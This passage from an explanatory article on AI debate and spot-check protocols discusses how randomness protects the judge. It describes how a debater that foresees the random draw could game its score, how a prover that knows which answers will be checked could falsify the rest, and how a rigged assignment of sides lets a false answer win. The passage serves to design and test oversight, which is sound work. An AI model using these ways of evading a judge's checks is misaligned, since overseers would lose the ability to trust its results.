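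An agent could gain even more by foreseeing the draw. If Alice's agent knows the random value and can predict Carol's probabilities, it can say "too low" whenever the claim will come out true and "too high" whenever it won't. In the example, its average gain rises from 0 to 0.48, before weighting. Carol's agent could also cheat by fitting its probabilities to a value it already knew. So both agents must fix their answers in each round before anyone draws the value.

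These draws seem avoidable. Carol's agent already gives a probability for every combination of answers, so code could average the score over all the combinations instead of drawing one. The average scores would stay the same, and there would be no draw for anyone to steer. With ten subclaims, the judge's software would have to work out the main claim for 1,024 combinations. This takes little compute if a formula connects the subclaims to the main claim, but a lot if a language model has to decide each time.

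In a training run, one developer usually controls both debaters and the random generator, so trusted randomness is easy to get. A debate between agents with rival operators would need a beacon or a joint coin flip.

### Spot checks with a single prover

Chen and colleagues return to a single prover for tasks whose result is robust, meaning it stays the same if a small share of the human answers behind it change. If a result can withstand changes to 10% of the answers, a cheating prover has to falsify more than 10% to change it. A judge who checks 44 answers at random will then miss all the false ones less than 1% of the time. The full protocols also have to check that the prover asked the right questions and combined the answers correctly. In some of them, the prover first sends a checksum, a short value calculated from its list of questions and answers, which works as a weak commitment.

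If the prover knew which answers the judge would check, it could falsify only the others, and robustness would no longer help. The method also doesn't work for every task, because some results depend on every answer. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority.

### Sides and speaking order

A debate may also need a random draw before it starts, to decide which model defends which answer and which speaks first. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that in much of the experimental work on debate, the two debaters differ only in who speaks first. A language model acting as judge may favour one position regardless of the arguments, much as models favour some places over others when they arrange multiple-choice answers.

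Suppose a judge picks the first speaker 60% of the time when the arguments are equally good. Drawing the speaking order fairly gives each side a 50% chance of winning. An operator who can choose the order raises its own side's chance to 60%, and one who can secretly re-draw once raises it to 55%.

Rigging the draw that assigns sides can do more harm. Suppose one model is so persuasive that it beats the other 70% of the time, whichever answer it defends. With a fair draw, the true answer wins half the debates. If someone rigs the draw so that the more persuasive model always defends the false answer, the true answer wins only 30%.

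Running every debate in both orders and with both assignments of sides removes the need for these draws. The judge can then average the scores, but this takes four debates instead of one. A fair draw requires fewer debates and works well over many of them, but it doesn't protect either side from an unlucky order in a single debate.

The papers on the two debate protocols prove theorems but don't run debates between models, so neither tests a steered draw. The closest evidence is the experiment in which models chose a rule only after reading a clock. Researchers could test this directly and fairly simply by running the same debates with a fair draw and with a draw that one debater sees in advance, then comparing how often the false answer wins.
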